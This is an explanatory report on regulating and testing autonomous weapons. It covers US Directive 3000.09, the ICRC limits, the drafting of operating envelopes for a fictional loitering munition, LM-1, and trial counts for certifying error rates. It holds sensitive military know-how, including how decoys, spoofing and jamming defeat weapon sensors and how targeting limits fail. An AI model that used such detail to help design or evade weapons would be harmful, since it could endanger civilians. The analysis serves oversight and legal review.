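- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only equipment as targets.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment.
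- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment.

An operator may select a group of targets for a semi-autonomous weapon, so whether a weapon is semi-autonomous can depend on what counts as a group. A group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. An officer who sends a munition to attack one column is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while a munition that searches a valley for any tank of a given model is autonomous and needs the senior review.

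The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense, a defence news site, that the exemption made an armed version of the robot dog Spot easier to develop. The two defensive exemptions are rough operating envelopes, since they restrict the purpose and the kind of target and require a supervisor. But they don't limit weather, terrain or the presence of civilians, and a gun that fires only at drones can still hit people standing behind them. An exempt weapon must still go through a legal review and testing.

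In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review. Senior officials then no longer have to check that the legal review is complete, but the military services must still conduct it under a separate provision that the waiver clause does not cover. According to AGORA, a public collection of AI laws and policies, Congress has since required the department to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing any waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and state how long it will last. Lawmakers may therefore not learn of a waiver until a month after it takes effect, and in a fast war most of the weapon's use may be over by then.

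### The order to revise the American directive

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update is meant to ensure that the department adopts AI with care and that the systems it adopts leave commanders' authority intact. The paragraph ordering the update does not mention tested conditions or operating limits. The deadline was 3 September 2026, so a reviewer working from the January 2023 wording should first check for a newer version.

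The debate over the revision is partly about which systems the directive should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the department should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. The choice also affects legal review. Article 36 covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons, and Buchan counts software that helps officers find targets as a means of warfare, even if a person makes the final decision. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a narrow definition can leave such software unreviewed.

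NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes too far in reporting that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific ways of testing it. The directive's 2023 text requires rigorous testing of weapons that contain AI and applies the department's ethical principles to them. It leaves the test methods to other officials and documents, so the claim about testing has some basis.

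Congress has been working on its own rules in the defence authorisation bill for 2027, the annual legislation that sets policy for the armed forces. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the committee's approval. To become law, the bill still has to pass both chambers with the same text and be signed by the president. In the autumn, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still pressing lawmakers to include robust safeguards in the bill. Lawmakers have a reason to prefer a statute, because the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its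 own directive. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon.

### Proposals for common limits

Under Article 36 and the national policies, each state chooses the conditions for its own weapons. The ICRC has proposed since 2021 that states agree on common ones. It would ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable, and those that target people. For the rest, it recommends limits of four kinds:

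- **Targets:** for example, only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.
- **Duration:** how long the weapon may operate.
- **Area and scale:** where it may operate and how much force it may apply.
- **Situation:** for example, only places where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

The ICRC would also require a human to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and deactivate it in time.

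The ICRC's list is stricter about civilians than the American directive, but it doesn't list enemy countermeasures separately. A tank-hunting weapon could satisfy all four limits and still fail against an army with good decoys. The limit on civilian presence also goes further than the proportionality rule, which permits some expected harm to civilians. The ICRC argues for this limit on the ground that whoever activates the weapon cannot foresee exactly what it will strike.

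Governments have discussed similar limits at meetings in Geneva of a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's working draft, known as the rolling text, contains language on keeping a weapon within a defined perimeter. A perimeter is one of the easier limits to write and to build into a machine, but it controls only where the weapon operates, so a model that confuses tractors with armoured vehicles will still do so inside it. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states declared in a joint statement to the group in September 2025 that they were ready to begin negotiations on the basis of the draft.

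| Text | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Binding law for parties to Additional Protocol I | Review of new weapons, with limits where use would be unlawful in some circumstances |
| US statute on waivers | Binding US law | Notice to Congress within 30 days |
| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 | National policy | An approved ODD based on demonstrated performance |
| U.S. Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 text) | National policy | Approval for stated missions, environments, targets and countermeasures |
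| ICRC recommendations | Proposal | Common limits on targets, duration, area and situation |
| Geneva rolling text | Draft | Use within a defined perimeter |

The Geneva discussions have run since 2014, and both the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. Even a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States has not joined Additional Protocol I in nearly fifty years.

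## Writing the limits: place, time, target class, civilian presence and countermeasures

The limits in a weapon's operating envelope have to be as objective as those in a car's ODD. Each condition therefore needs a unit or a list of categories, a boundary, and a person or sensor assigned to check it.

Some conditions are much easier to check than others. A weapon can measure its own position and count the minutes since launch. It can only infer from its sensor data whether a shape is a tank or how thick the smoke is, and the inference may be wrong. Its sensors usually can't detect whether a family is sheltering in a barn, so the commander has to rely on outside intelligence.

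### Conditions a weapon can measure

The simplest way to limit the area is a polygon of map coordinates. The weapon checks its position against the polygon using satellite navigation or, if an enemy jams the signal, inertial sensors that estimate its movement from its acceleration. Inertial estimates become less accurate over time. If the error grows by a quarter of a metre per second, then after 20 minutes of jamming the weapon could be 300 metres from its calculated position, so the boundary needs a safety margin at least that wide. Spoofing, in which an enemy sends false satellite signals, is worse than jamming because it can shift the calculated position without setting off an alarm. The margin also has to allow for the explosion, since a strike just inside the boundary can kill people outside it.

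Duration is easier still to limit, because the weapon needs only a clock. The drafter has to state when the clock starts and what happens when time runs out. The ICRC recounts that states dealt with a similar problem in 1907, when they agreed that automatic contact mines at sea must become harmless once their user loses control of them. A time limit does not restrict how much a weapon can destroy before time runs out, so the ICRC also recommends a maximum number of engagements. The Convention on Cluster Munitions contains a comparable cap. Among other conditions, a weapon is exempt from the convention's ban only if it holds fewer than ten submunitions, each of which engages a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically.

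The envelope can name the sensors that must be working and the self-tests they must pass. It should also state whether the weapon may continue if a sensor fails. A self-test can easily miss the faults that matter most. For example, it may confirm that a camera has power and is sending images even though mud covers half the lens.

A limit on communications might require a link to an operator, with a maximum delay and a maximum gap between messages. The weapon can time both, but it cannot detect whether the operator is paying attention or whether the picture they are looking at is out of date. A strict limit also conflicts with one of the main reasons for buying autonomous weapons, which is that they keep working when the link fails.

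That conflict appears in a set of fictional battles that the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) produced for governments to discuss. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026), by Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, lists the variables for each battle, such as weather, electronic interference and risk to civilians, and gives each a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version. In one scenario, a supply convoy drives towards a mountain pass where aircraft will lose sight of it. In the adverse versions, interference cuts the data link, and any delay makes the attack infeasible "unless conducted with autonomous systems". An envelope that requires a working link would rule out using the weapon in this battle, where its autonomy would be most useful.

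### Conditions a weapon has to infer

Drafters can describe terrain by land cover, slope or the share of ground under trees. A weapon can look up the terrain at its position on a map, but the map may be years old, and shelling or a harvest can change the ground in a day. Broad categories also hide differences that affect a learned model. "Woodland" covers both bare branches in January and full leaf in July. In a forest scenario by Persi Paoli and colleagues, the canopy varies along a network of trails, so one label for the whole forest would be wrong for part of the route.

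Weather limits can be written in standard units, such as millimetres of rain per hour and metres of visibility. The height of the sun is a convenient measure of light because a computer can calculate it from the date, time and position. Cloud and smoke are harder to measure, because the nearest weather station may be 30 kilometres away and no station reports the smoke from a burning truck. The weapon has to estimate smoke from its own images, for example from a loss of contrast, but an image in which smoke hides everything can look much like one of an empty field.

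Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that sensors cannot measure every operating condition directly. Their example is the weather in a photograph, which affects the model's input although no instrument reports it. They recommend listing such conditions anyway and making sure that the dataset covers them. This helps during training, but a weapon in flight can still only estimate these conditions.

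### Target class

The envelope can define targets by physical type, such as tracked armoured vehicles or a particular model of radar. This works best for objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. It works badly for civilian vehicles that enemy soldiers have taken over because, as the ICRC points out, a utility truck used by soldiers may look just like one full of fleeing civilians.

Better image recognition would not solve this problem. In one of UNIDIR's scenarios, a convoy includes several commercial vehicles, and one of them is carrying specialised munitions or parts for air defences, but nobody knows which. A model could correctly identify the make of every truck and still have no basis for choosing among them, because the difference is in the cargo.

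Whether a person is a lawful target can depend on their intentions. The ICRC describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A camera would record the same actions whatever the thief's reason. But a thief acting for personal gain keeps their legal protection from attack, while one taking the weapons to help the other side loses it during the theft.

Even a physical type as distinctive as tracked armour needs exceptions, which either the weapon must recognise or the commander must check for. Some armies build ambulances on the same chassis as their troop carriers, and an emblem may be the only visible sign that these ambulances are legally protected. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest asking whether a weapon's training data included the emblems in local use, since a model trained only on red crosses might not recognise a red crescent. A burned-out tank still has the shape of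 a tank, but destroying it again gains nothing. Friendly forces may also drive the same model of vehicle as the enemy.

The check that an object belongs to the approved class is also circular, because the weapon makes it with the same learned model whose mistakes the envelope is supposed to contain. The drafter can require the model to attach a high confidence score to its answer, but models sometimes give high scores to wrong answers.

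How often the weapon picks the wrong object also depends on what else is in the area. Suppose its model recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 2% of tractors for tanks. In an area with five tanks and five tractors, it would flag an average of 4.75 tanks and 0.1 tractors, so about 2% of the flagged vehicles would be tractors. At harvest time there might be 50 tractors. The model would then flag an average of one tractor, and the share of mistakes would rise to about 17% even though its error rates had not changed. A limit on target class therefore also needs a limit on the number of civilian objects in the area that resemble the target.

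### Civilian presence

A drafter could express civilian presence as a number of people, a density, a distance to the nearest inhabited building, or a requirement that no civilians be present. Information about civilians comes from drones, patrols, informants and local officials. The weapon's own cameras may pick out people in the open, but they will miss anyone in a cellar.

Density is tempting because it gives a single number to compare with a threshold. Suppose that a warhead is dangerous within 20 metres of the point of impact, a circle of about 1,260 square metres, and that 50 civilians live in each square kilometre. If they were spread evenly, then

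expected civilians in the circle = density × area = 50 × 0.00126, or about 0.06.

That would mean one civilian casualty for every 16 strikes if people were spread evenly, but all 50 may live in one hamlet, and the enemy may have parked beside it. In UNIDIR's scenario of an army massing on a border, temporary command posts share sites with civilian buildings, while armoured vehicles stand along treelines and in fields across 30 to 40 kilometres of front. The average population density over such an area would be a very poor guide to the harm from any particular strike.

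Proportionality depends on the military value of the target as well as the expected harm to civilians, so even a perfect forecast of casualties would not settle whether an attack is proportionate. The same harm could be acceptable in destroying a gun that is shelling a town and excessive in destroying a lone supply vehicle. The ICRC also counts foreseeable indirect harm. For example, a strike that cuts the power to a water pumping station can hurt thousands of people even if nobody is near the explosion. A threshold can still serve as a crude way to keep the weapon out of places where proportionality would be difficult to judge, but it cannot replace the commander's judgement in the remaining places.

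The information also goes out of date within minutes. If nobody can watch the area continuously, the commander needs an empty buffer zone around it, wide enough that people outside cannot walk in before the weapon stops searching:

width of buffer = speed of civilians × (age of the information + time the weapon stays active).

Suppose drone footage showed ten minutes ago that the area was empty, and the weapon will search for 20 minutes. People walking at 5 kilometres per hour could cover 2.5 kilometres in that half-hour, so the buffer must be at least 2.5 kilometres wide. Cutting the search to five minutes would halve it. For cars at 50 kilometres per hour, the buffer for the full half-hour would have to be 25 kilometres wide, which is unworkable in most countries. Someone must therefore close the roads, or keep watching them and be able to call off the attack.

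The ICRC similarly reads the law as requiring commanders to gather and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. An envelope can support that duty by setting a maximum age for the last observation. This limit is more useful than one on density because a staff officer can check it against a clock.

### Countermeasures

Reviewers can write countermeasures only as a list of items such as camouflage nets, inflatable decoys, smoke, jamming and spoofing, preferably with the types and strengths that engineers have tested. Intelligence officers have to find out which ones the enemy uses. The weapon may detect jamming because its receiver picks up noise instead of a signal, but it cannot detect a decoy that it misclassifies as a target.

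The list of countermeasures has to match the weapon's sensors. The ICRC compares this to guided bombs, whose users need to know whether a bomb steers by satellite or by laser, because spoofing can defeat satellite guidance and a smoke screen can defeat a laser. Similarly, an inflatable tank may fool a daylight camera but not a thermal camera that detects engine heat, unless the enemy puts a heater inside.

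A list of countermeasures cannot include tricks that no reviewer knows about. The drafter could add a clause excluding "any other countermeasure that impairs the weapon", but that has the same fault as the catch-all about bad weather in Mercedes' permit. Commanders need the list to obey it, but an enemy who captures a copy learns which tricks the engineers have tested and can guess which ones they have not. The damage to the scheme depends on how often enemies find new tricks and how soon the other side hears of them.

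### How aviation turns conditions into data

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sets out a method for turning an aircraft's operating conditions into requirements for training data. Engineers first define the conditions in which the whole aircraft must work, including environmental parameters such as temperature, operational parameters such as altitude, and the health of the system. They then assign part of this domain to the component that contains the learned model, and part of that to the model itself. The ranges at each level determine what data the engineers must collect, which conditions the model must handle, and which conditions other parts of the system must keep from reaching it.

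The worked example is a flight envelope, the combinations of speed and altitude at which an aircraft may fly. A component that helps with take-off has to cover speeds from zero to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few recordings of take-offs below sea level to train a model on, so the engineers restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above, and the rest of the component has to prevent it from processing anything lower. An army with too few images of snowy ground could likewise exclude snow from the model's limits, even if the weapon can fly well in it.

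Kaakai and colleagues then sort the data into categories. The table pairs their flight examples with possible equivalents for a weapon.

| Category | Meaning | Take-off example | Possible weapon equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data well inside the limits | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet | A tank in a field at noon |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level | The heaviest permitted rain, at noon |
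| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at sea level | The heaviest permitted rain in the last permitted light |
| Infeasible corner case | An extreme combination that should not occur | A standing start at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways | Thick dust in steady rain |
| Outlier | Data outside the limits | Mach 0.5 at sea level | A tank in snow, if snow is excluded |
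| Inlier | False data that an error has moved inside the limits | 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 | A position in the wrong coordinate system |
| Novelty | Data inside every listed limit that a missing parameter should have excluded | An ordinary speed and altitude in unusually warm air | A tank under a new kind of camouflage |

The category of novelty matters most for weapons. In the flight example, the engineers listed speed and altitude but forgot air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. The model receives ordinary-looking inputs and responds as if the air were cooler. Kaakai and colleagues warn that a monitor may be unable to detect novelty during operation, because engineers would have listed the missing feature as a parameter if they had known to look for it. An unknown countermeasure is the same kind of omission,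 but an enemy is actively searching for it.

The best defence Kaakai and colleagues offer is to work harder at identifying parameters before approval. A monitor might also catch some model outputs that fall outside a plausible range, and comparing independent sensors can help to expose inliers. Engineers can fill some of the remaining gaps using experience in service. Heavy cargo aircraft, for instance, often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the engineers would have to exclude them or raise the limit to Mach 0.5. This is a sound way to organise the work, but Kaakai and colleagues illustrate it with a notional aircraft and do not measure whether it makes a system safer.

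Werner and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, provide a table format for recording the limits. Each row lists a condition, whether it is included or excluded, and its permitted values. Two further columns give the distribution, meaning how often each value should occur, and the sensor that provides the data. An army could adopt both columns almost unchanged. A commander planning a mission at dusk could see from the distribution column that, for example, dusk made up only a tenth of the expected use. An empty entry in the sensor column would mark a limit the weapon cannot check.

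In this format, including a condition permits it in every combination with the other included conditions, so a drafter who permits rain and dusk has also permitted rain at dusk. Engineers also assume that any condition missing from the table has no effect, and they must then validate that assumption. For a weapon, it would be safer to treat an unlisted target or countermeasure as forbidden. That rule could not extend to every unlisted condition, because no table could list everything that might affect a camera.

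### Brimstone

Britain has had a missile with programmable limits on place and target since 2005. Brimstone, made by the European company MBDA, is an anti-armour missile with a radar seeker. According to the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone*, it began as a Cold War design for use against armoured formations. In its original mode, the missile finds its own target after launch, and the crew have no further part in the attack. Whether that makes it an autonomous weapon depends partly on whether choosing a column of tanks counts as choosing a target. Brimstone is not known to use machine learning, but the same kinds of limits would suit a weapon that did.

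*The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by a Royal Air Force squadron leader, lists the settings as a target position, points at which to start and stop searching, a point of self-destruction and a mode of attack. If the missile has found no target by the stop point, it flies on until it destroys itself. Army Technology, a trade publication, explains that delaying the search lets the missile pass safely over friendly troops. It adds that the crew can program the missile to accept targets only inside a specified area, and that the missile can pick out armoured vehicles while ignoring cars and houses. CSIS calls the search area a "kill box".

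In the service trials, 21 of the 22 missiles hit. Mulholland reports that the trials covered every mode of attack, single shots and salvoes, and both stationary and moving targets. He does not break the result down by weather, terrain or the presence of decoys, so the reported result shows that the missile worked but not where its limits should be.

Rather than rely on the box in its next wars, the RAF issued an urgent requirement in May 2008 for a new seeker that would let a person guide the missile, to reduce the risk of collateral damage. The missile was first used in operations in 2009 and has since served over Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya and Syria. A box and a self-destruct point work well when nearly every vehicle in the area belongs to an enemy tank division. They help much less against one vehicle among civilian traffic, where the RAF wanted a person to choose the target.

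### A specimen envelope

LM-1 is a loitering munition invented here to show how these limits fit together. It has one warhead, a daylight camera, a thermal camera and a learned model for recognising tracked armoured vehicles. Its approval contains six fixed limits.

| Parameter | LM-1's limit | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A box of at most 3 by 3 kilometres, with no strike within 300 metres of its edge | The munition, from its position |
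| Duration | 20 minutes from activation | The munition, from its clock |
| Sensor health | Both cameras pass their self-tests | The munition |
| Communications | No gap of more than ten seconds in the operator's link | The munition |
| Target class | Tanks, tracked infantry fighting vehicles and tracked self-propelled guns, but no medical vehicles or wrecks; no friendly armour in the box | The munition infers the type; the commander locates friendly forces |
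| Civilian presence | Nobody seen in the box or within 2.5 kilometres of it, in an observation at most ten minutes old at activation; roads closed or watched throughout | The commander, from drones and patrols |

Terrain, light, weather, smoke and countermeasures vary between missions, so the approval permits four levels of each. It does not cover any other conditions, including snow, full night and heavy rain.

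| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground cover | Grassland | Bare or ploughed soil | Scattered trees and hedges | Woodland edge |
| Height of the sun | Above 30° | 10° to 30° | 0° to 10° | Up to 6° below the horizon |
| Weather | Dry, visibility over 5 km | Light rain, below 2.5 mm per hour | Moderate rain, 2.5 to 7.6 mm per hour | Mist, visibility 2 to 5 km |
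| Smoke or dust | None | Up to 10% of the vehicle's outline hidden | 10% to 25% hidden | 25% to 40% hidden |
| Countermeasures | None | Camouflage nets | Inflatable decoys | Jamming of satellite navigation |

The second table fits on half a page but permits 1,024 combinations of conditions (4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4). The approval implies that LM-1 works acceptably in all of them, which would take a great deal of testing to confirm. The countermeasure levels are also mutually exclusive, so an enemy who uses nets and decoys together takes the munition outside its envelope, and a competent enemy probably would use both. The drafter could add a level for each mixture, but that would add hundreds more combinations.

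LM-1 can calculate the height of the sun exactly. It needs a map and its cameras to estimate ground cover, and a weather report to supplement its own readings of rain. It measures smoke by how much of a vehicle is hidden, which it can estimate only after it has found the vehicle. It depends on intelligence from the commander about nets and decoys.

UNIDIR's border scenario is a hard test for this envelope. The enemy's armoured vehicles are the right kind of target, and the treelines and fields are permitted ground. The farming hamlets nearby are the problem, because the 9-square-kilometre search box and its buffer together cover nearly 60 square kilometres, all of which must be empty of civilians. In the adverse version of the scenario, military and civilian vehicles mix on the village roads, which rules out LM-1. In the favourable version, civilians are well away from the main military concentrations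 and the weather clears, so a commander might find a few places along the front where the munition could lawfully search.

The uncertain version is probably closest to what a real commander would face. Civilian numbers vary from place to place, the weather is changing, and the radar returns suggest spoofing but do not prove it. LM-1's envelope requires someone to have seen that the area is empty. A lack of reports about civilians does not meet that requirement, so the munition stays on the ground.

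## Testing a weapon inside its limits, and what the results can certify

Tests can show how often a learned weapon makes mistakes in the conditions where engineers tried it. A reviewer who approves the weapon on that evidence issues a conditional certificate. For LM-1, the example munition with 1,024 permitted combinations of conditions, the certificate might read: "Inside the operating envelope, and when conditions occur in about the same proportions as in the tests, LM-1 wrongly selects fewer than 1% of the objects it must not attack."

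The 1% no longer applies if LM-1 flies over snow, which its envelope excludes, or if it stays inside the envelope but spends most of its time in conditions that were rare in the tests.

A trial here means one encounter with an object that LM-1 must not attack, such as a tractor, and an error occurs when LM-1 selects that object as a target. Measuring how often LM-1 misses tanks requires separate trials. The 1% figure is only an example, because neither Article 36 nor the other rules of armed conflict set a maximum error rate.

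### How many trials it takes to show a low error rate

Suppose LM-1's true error rate is exactly 1%. It then has a 99% chance of getting through one trial without an error, and a chance of 0.99ⁿ of getting through n independent trials. Testers want enough trials to make such a clean run unlikely, and by convention they set the limit at 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

LM-1 therefore has to complete 299 trials without an error. A munition with an error rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most one time in 20, so engineers say that a pass shows an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

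The test also often fails weapons that meet the limit. A munition with an error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would make at least one error in 299 trials about 78% of the time. Testers can allow for this by planning 473 trials with one permitted error, which gives the same confidence. But they have to choose the number of trials before they start. If a maker can repeat the 299-trial test and report only a successful run, a munition with a 1% error rate has about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

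By this standard, the 21 hits in 22 firings that Mulholland reported for Brimstone are weak evidence. Even if the firings were independent, they rule out only a miss rate above about 20%. Live missiles are expensive, but engineers can test LM-1's recognition much more cheaply by carrying its cameras on an aircraft.

The trials also have to be independent. A thousand video frames of one tractor in one field are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Errors in combat won't be independent either, because every LM-1 carries the same model. If ten of them fly over a farm with an unusual tractor, they will probably all make the same mistake.

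### Combinations of conditions

A clean run on open grassland at noon is poor evidence of how a weapon will perform at a woodland edge at dusk. A reviewer could therefore demand 299 clean trials in every combination of conditions that the envelope permits. LM-1 has five factors with four levels each, which makes 1,024 combinations and 306,176 trials. At 20 trials a day, testing would take about 42 years.

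Testers can avoid most of this work by testing only 16 combinations, chosen so that every pair of levels occurs together exactly once. Mist, for example, appears once with inflatable decoys and once with a woodland edge. This design takes 16 × 299 = 4,784 trials, or about eight months.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials in one combination | In 16 combinations | In all 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
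| 10% | 29 | 464 | 29,696 |
| 5% | 59 | 944 | 60,416 |
| 1% | 299 | 4,784 | 306,176 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 47,920 | 3,066,880 |

However, the 16 combinations include only a quarter of the possible sets of three levels, and they are less than 2% of all possible combinations. LM-1 might handle mist with decoys, mist at a woodland edge and decoys at a woodland edge, yet fail when all three occur together. Testers of ordinary software often accept this risk because many faults depend on only one or two settings. It is less clear that testers should accept it for a model that has learned its rules from images, especially when an enemy is looking for the combination that defeats it.

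Aviation engineers have a similar problem. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies civil aircraft, has published draft guidance that calls for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" but doesn't specify how developers should demonstrate it. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose that engineers divide each condition into ranges, list every combination of ranges, and strike out those that are impossible or irrelevant to safety. The engineers then check the remaining combinations against the tests already done and list the gaps for further testing.

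Stefani and colleagues applied this to a system that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions, and cut the number of combinations by roughly 60%. The same cut would leave LM-1 with about 410 combinations and 122,000 trials. A cut that large probably isn't possible for LM-1, because the laws of motion rule out some collisions between aircraft but don't prevent an army from putting decoys at a woodland edge in the rain.

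Stefani and colleagues' measure also counts a combination as covered after a single data point. This is sensible for finding gaps, but one clean trial is compatible with an error rate of up to 95%. They call coverage a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it. A maker could therefore report complete coverage of LM-1's envelope after 1,024 trials and still have almost no evidence about any particular combination.

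### The mix of conditions

Suppose that LM-1's error rate is 0.5% in clear conditions and 8% in smoke that its envelope permits. If a tenth of its encounters take place in smoke, then

overall error rate = 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.25%.

A later battle might have smoke in 60% of encounters:

overall error rate = 0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 8% = 5%.

LM-1's error rate has quadrupled even though it never left its envelope. A monitor that worked perfectly but checked only the envelope's limits would have detected no violation.

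If the reviewer knows both error rates, they can calculate how much smoke is tolerable. Each extra percentage point of encounters in smoke adds 0.075 percentage points to the average error rate, so a ceiling of 2% allows smoke in at most a fifth of encounters. But this average describes a whole campaign, while the rules on distinction and proportionality apply to each attack. A commander about to launch LM-1 into smoke faces an error rate of 8%, whatever the campaign average, so the reviewer may prefer to exclude smoke altogether.

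Reviewers should therefore ask for the results in each condition, including the number of trials and errors, and for the mix of conditions behind any overall figure. They also need results at the boundaries. LM-1's highest level of smoke hides 25% to 40% of a vehicle's outline, so testers who hid 26% every time would have tested that level without going near its limit. Random testing rarely produces trials in which several conditions are near their limits at once. If testers set five conditions independently and uniformly at random within their permitted ranges, only one trial in 100,000 would fall in the most difficult tenth of all five ranges.

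Trials slightly beyond the limits are useful too. If LM-1's error rate rises from 2% to 3% as the smoke thickens from 40% to 45%, a small misjudgement by the commander does little harm. If the rate jumps to 30%, the reviewer should lower the limit to leave a margin.

### Who holds the test images

Developers who have seen the test images can adjust the model until it does well on them, sometimes without meaning to. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the US Department of Defense's rules for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testing examines whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. To address the problem of developers fitting a model to the test, the manual requires an independent test set. This set may not share any item with the development data, and testers may not show it to the developers. It must include both familiar examples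 and ones unlike the training data, and testers should enlarge it over time.

To address the problem of combinations, the manual also suggests that testers judge whether their data are sufficient partly by comparing the interactions between features in the data with those in the real environment. Testers must consider what might push a system outside its expected limits and include cases for it in their test plans. Testing must also cover attempts to deceive the model or tamper with its data.

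According to the manual, training a model twice on the same images may produce two different models, because training has a random element. Compressing a model to fit a small onboard computer may also change its performance. Results from a laboratory version of LM-1's model therefore cannot certify the version that flies.

The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It would cover LM-1's recognition model, which learns from labelled images, but not a search routine trained by reinforcement learning to choose where to fly. The manual also does not set a pass mark for error rates.

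High recognition scores also don't guarantee that the weapon will hit the right target. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, cautions that technical measures of a component or system may not correlate directly with how well the system performs in operations. LM-1 could classify vehicles correctly and still strike the wrong one because its position estimate was off or it lost track of the target in the last seconds, so some of the trials have to use the whole munition.

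### What simulation adds

A computer can run 306,176 trials in far less time than a test range can. It can also simulate scenes that would be dangerous or impossible to arrange, such as civilians close to a target or an enemy decoy that the army has photographed but never captured. Engineers run the munition's actual model on artificial images, so the outputs are real, but the images may not affect the model as real ones would. For example, simulated smoke may look convincing to a person but lack the uneven wisps that confuse the model.

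Running more trials does not correct for an unrealistic simulation. With 100,000 simulated trials and an error rate of 0.5%, chance would affect the result by only about 0.05 percentage points either way, but the real rate could still be 8% if the simulated smoke is easier to handle than real smoke. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) distinguishes random uncertainty, which shrinks with more samples, from systematic uncertainty, which does not, and requires estimates of both.

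Testers check a simulator by running live trials under particular conditions, simulating the same conditions and comparing the results. The manual forbids validating a simulation with the data used to build it, so testers need new data for this comparison. Otherwise, a simulator could pass just by reproducing the trials engineers had tuned it to match.

A few dozen live trials can expose a poor simulator. If the true error rate in smoke were 8%, LM-1 would have less than a 5% chance of completing 36 live trials without an error. Confirming a very low error rate takes many more trials, because showing that the rate is below 0.5% requires 598 without an error. A reviewer will therefore often know that a simulator is not badly wrong without knowing whether its figures are accurate.

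The Department of Defense also ties each simulation to a region of the weapon's operational envelope. Testers must vary the conditions systematically, state how much of the envelope the live data cover, and say which assumptions support the rest. Where live data are missing, they may use expert review, compare the simulation with a more detailed one or, in some cases, extrapolate from well-established physical laws. According to the manual, missing live data may sometimes rule out using the simulation in that part of the envelope.

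This is a sound approach for LM-1. Physics gives a good idea of how warm a tank's engine looks through a thermal camera on a cold evening, so engineers could reasonably fill a gap between two tested temperatures. They have no comparable basis for predicting what an enemy will drape over the tank. They could run live trials on the 16 combinations in the design and use simulation to search the other 1,008 for weak spots. Any weak spot found would be a reason for more live trials. Finding none would be some reassurance, but how much would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

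The Department of Defense has since added more detailed guidance for testers. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development, and its *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025) covers simulation.

### Learning assurance in aviation

Engineers can trace each piece of code in ordinary aircraft software back to a requirement, but they cannot do this with a learned model. EASA addresses this with learning assurance, which Werner and colleagues describe as all the actions needed to be sufficiently confident that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component performs as required. Certifiers examine the data and the training as well as the finished product.

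Engineers draw the process as a W made of two Vs. In the first V, they write requirements, define the component's ODD, collect matching data, and train and test the model. In the second, they install the model in the aircraft's hardware and software and test it again. The ODD also records how common each condition should be, so the aviation process already provides the stated mix of conditions that a reviewer of LM-1 would need.

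In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) describes assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities ask applicants where that domain ends, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions. These questions would suit a weapons review almost as well.

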